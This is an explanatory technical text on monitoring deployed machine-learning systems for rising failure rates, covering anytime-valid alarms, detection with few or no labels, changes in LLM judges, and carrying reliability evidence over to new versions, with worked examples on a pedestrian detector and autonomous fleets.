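After release, the operator can check a sample of outputs and look for a rise in the failure rate. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is valid if the operator runs it once. If the operator runs it every week on new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. If the weekly tests also reuse earlier data, that chance grows more slowly but still grows. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) warns that any such test, repeated on an endless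 stream of data, will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested a common check on language models that score other models' answers. The check compares the scoring model's recent scores with human labels after every new observation. Although it was set to a 5% false-alarm rate, it raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

The operator could instead divide the 5% among all future tests. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas consider, each test's share shrinks with the square of its number, so the first test gets 3% and the 52nd gets 0.001%. This keeps the total below 5%, but later tests become so strict that they detect real problems late.

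### The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas

Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid dividing the false-alarm rate among separate tests by using a bound that stays valid however often the operator looks at it. For a system that either passes or fails, their method has four steps:

1. Before release, calculate an upper confidence bound U on the failure probability from the test results.
2. Choose a tolerance ε, the largest increase that is acceptable.
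3. After each new demand with a known correct answer, update a lower confidence bound L on the failure probability since release.
4. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U + ε.

If the failure probability has risen by no more than ε, a false alarm can occur only if U is too low or L is too high at some point. Each of these errors has a 2.5% risk, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The operator can also replace U + ε with a fixed limit, such as the 0.5% limit on the pedestrian detector's miss rate.

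One way to construct L is with imaginary bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets that the detector's miss rate is above 0.5%. Each missed pedestrian multiplies the money by 1.72, and each detected one multiplies it by 0.9964. If the miss rate is exactly 0.5%, the average factor is

0.005 × 1.72 + 0.995 × 0.9964 = 1.000,

so the gambler expects no profit. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the money then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. An operator who raises the alarm at 20 units therefore accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm over the system's whole life. To get L, the operator runs one such game for every possible miss rate and takes the lowest rate at which the gambler has not yet won. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses similar bets to test which settings of a model's decision threshold still keep its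 risk below a limit.

In the taxi fleet, where the miss rate is 0.86%, the gambler needs about 3,000 pedestrians on average to reach 20 units. At a miss rate of 2%, the average falls to about 450. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows more generally that its own method's expected detection delay shrinks as the shift becomes more harmful.

The method does not flag harmless shifts. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a network on handwritten digits that they had blurred, moved sideways or overlaid with zigzags, and set a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only the sideways movement was consistently harmful, although it probably looks the least serious to a person.

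If the failure probability keeps changing, L has to track its average since release, and Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound that allows for this. After a long good record, the average can be slow to reflect a recent problem. Suppose the pedestrian detector's miss rate jumps from 0.29% to 2%. The average takes another 1,400 pedestrians to pass 0.5% if the jump comes after 10,000 pedestrians, and another 14,000 if it comes after 100,000. The operator can instead start a new test at every demand and raise an alarm when any of the tests does, but this will cause occasional false alarms. If each test has a false-alarm risk of one in 10,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 demands.

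### Monitoring with few labels or none

The alarm depends on correct answers, which may arrive late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a lender may learn of a default only months after granting the loan.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing answers with a second model that predicts which inputs the first will get wrong. They use labelled data to choose a cutoff for the second model's score and monitor the share of new inputs above it. The false-alarm guarantee requires that good outputs wrongly flagged as errors do not become more common. They tested the method on income classifiers trained on US census data from single states and applied to other states and years. It detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were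 false. Like other checks without labels, it would miss the change in the blood-pressure threshold.

D3M, the disagreement detector described earlier, needs neither labels nor the training data after release. But Nguyen and colleagues set its false-alarm rate for each batch of inputs separately. With a 10% rate per batch, an operator who ran it on a new batch every week would almost certainly get a false alarm within a year.

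*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to judge many unlabelled inputs and corrects its bias with a few labelled ones, which removes the need for assumptions about the second model. If the second model predicts a 2.5% failure rate on the labelled inputs and the true rate is 2%, it overestimates by 0.5 percentage points. A prediction of 3% on the unlabelled inputs is then corrected to 2.5%. In the paper's experiments, each step supplied one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones.

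| Task | Limit exceeded at step | Alarm with both kinds of data | Alarm with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with growing noise | 600 | 760 | 800 |
| Language model with harder questions | 280 | 500 | 530 |

The unlabelled data shortened the delay modestly, by 20% and 12%, and Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm on the images.

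An alarm can also come from a change in the oracle. If the oracle is a language model judge, its supplier may update it without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge rescore a fixed set of human-labelled answers at regular intervals. Changes in the product cannot affect these old answers, so a growing gap between the judge's scores and the human labels suggests that the judge has changed. The method correctly identified the cause in all 60 runs with a real judge update and in 110 of 120 runs after a switch to a stricter scoring prompt.

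Faults in data processing can look like changes in the population. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. If customers listen less, more of them will cancel. If a faulty database query records their activity as zero, the data look similar but the customers are as loyal as before. Leest and colleagues simulated both cases and used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1. The average error was 0.01 for the real change in behaviour. For the faulty query it was 0.16, larger than the 0.09 error from assuming no change.

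An operator can monitor some conditions of a claim without judging any outputs. For example, if the claim covers operation with up to 40% of encounters at night, the operator only has to log the time of each encounter. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) describes alarms for data that no longer fit a declared set of distributions, again with a limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

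### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Retraining the system after an alarm creates a new version, and strictly speaking, its test count starts at zero. This is one reason to retrain only when necessary. In a study of 1.35 million loans, Rahman and Tabassum found that selective retraining cut retraining costs by about 73% compared with annual retraining, with only a modest loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers by risk.

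IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too strict, because a small change rarely makes a system much less reliable. They use conservative Bayesian inference, the method applied earlier to dependent tests. It takes the least favourable prior that fits a few defensible beliefs, so the assessor doesn't have to specify a complete prior, whose arbitrary details can decide the result when failures are rare.

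Zhao and colleagues apply this to fatal accidents. American drivers had 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013, and a developer aims for a rate a hundred times lower. Let θ be the assessor's confidence before road testing that the car meets this goal, g the goal and h the human rate. The least favourable prior puts the rest of the belief just above h. After n miles without a fatal accident, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

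θ(1 − g)^n / [θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − h)^n].

For 95% confidence, this requires 69 million miles if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%, compared with 275 million under the zero-failure formula. A strong prior therefore greatly reduces the mileage required, but the developer has to justify that prior with other evidence, such as verification of a simple emergency-braking system.

To apply evidence about an old version to a new one, the assessor also needs some confidence that the new version is no less reliable. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that the old version fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, and 95% confident that the new one is at least as reliable. The chance that at least one of these beliefs is wrong is at most 6%, so even before testing the new version, the assessor can be at least 94% confident that it also fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand.

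Salako and colleagues list arguments that could support such a belief. The new version may be the old one with an extra safety monitor, or with known faults removed. The same reasoning applies to a new environment with fewer difficult demands, so evidence from the taxi fleet could support a claim for the first fleet, where fewer pedestrians appear at night. None of these arguments is certain. Repairs, for example, sometimes introduce new faults.

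Testers who know that certain demands are harder for this system can argue that it will do no worse where those demands are rarer, but if they know only that such demands were harder for earlier systems, they can argue this only on average.

### From past operation to the next ten months

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) uses a similar calculation to predict whether a fleet will have an accident in the next few months. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a vehicle's safety software has no dangerous faults, and holds no other beliefs about the software's failure probability. After the fleet operates for two months without an accident, the assessor wants to know how likely it is to operate for another ten months without one.

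If the software is faulty, let x be its chance of getting through two months without an accident. Its chance of getting through all 12 months is x^6. Given two safe months, the probability of ten more is

(0.9 + 0.1 × x^6) / (0.9 + 0.1 × x).

The assessor doesn't know x, so uses the value that gives the lowest confidence, about 0.69. Faulty software with this x often survives the first two months but has only a 16% chance of surviving the next ten. The assessor can therefore be at least 94% confident of ten more months without an accident. After ten safe months, the same calculation gives 97% for the following ten.

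The calculation has four conditions:

- Neither the vehicles nor their use changes. A software update ends the calculation unless the assessor can show that the new version is no worse.
- Accidents on different trips are independent and equally likely.
- Evidence supports the initial 90%. Bishop and colleagues find such confidence plausible for simple safety monitors on vehicles in a mine or factory, but generally not for the complex software of consumer cars.
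- No accident has occurred. A single accident caused by the software would show that it has a fault, and the guaranteed confidence would disappear.

Fleet growth shortens the period the evidence covers. If a fleet starts with no vehicles and grows at a constant rate, its total mileage grows with the square of time. Two months of safe operation then support the same 94% confidence for only about three more months, because the larger fleet covers the same distance sooner.

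### What a claim should record

Other people can tell when a claim has lapsed only if someone has recorded what it depended on. The table shows a possible record for the invented pedestrian detector, using its earlier test results. Those results support a miss rate below 1% with 95% confidence if at most a quarter of pedestrians appear at night.

| Entry | Example | Reason to reassess |
|---|---|---|
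| Version | Network, camera, processor and supporting software | Any of them changes |
| Profile and date | Logs from January to June 2026, with at most a quarter of pedestrians at night | The night share passes a quarter, or the review date arrives |
| Conditions of use | City streets without snow, a driver who supervises, no deliberate attacks | A new city, the first snow, less attentive drivers, signs of an attack |
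| Oracle | Human labels, and a miss within 40 metres counts as a failure | A new distance or labelling rule |
| Results | 9 misses in 9,000 by day and 20 in 1,000 at night | The alarm on the miss rate goes off |

Software can check the version automatically. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a system that answers questions from several document collections attaches to each message a digest, a short code calculated from the component's contents. Before answering, the system compares this digest with the one recorded when the certificate was issued. The comparison catches an unannounced update at once, whereas the regular checks that ISO/IEC 24029-3 would require might come months later. It cannot detect new user habits or a new kind of attack, so the operator still needs the alarms.

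A lapsed claim does not always require new tests. If the night share rises to 35% and nothing else changes, the assessor can recalculate the bound from the recorded results, which gives 1.2%. But if the supplier replaces the processor, the assessor needs either new tests or a convincing argument that the detector is no worse than before.
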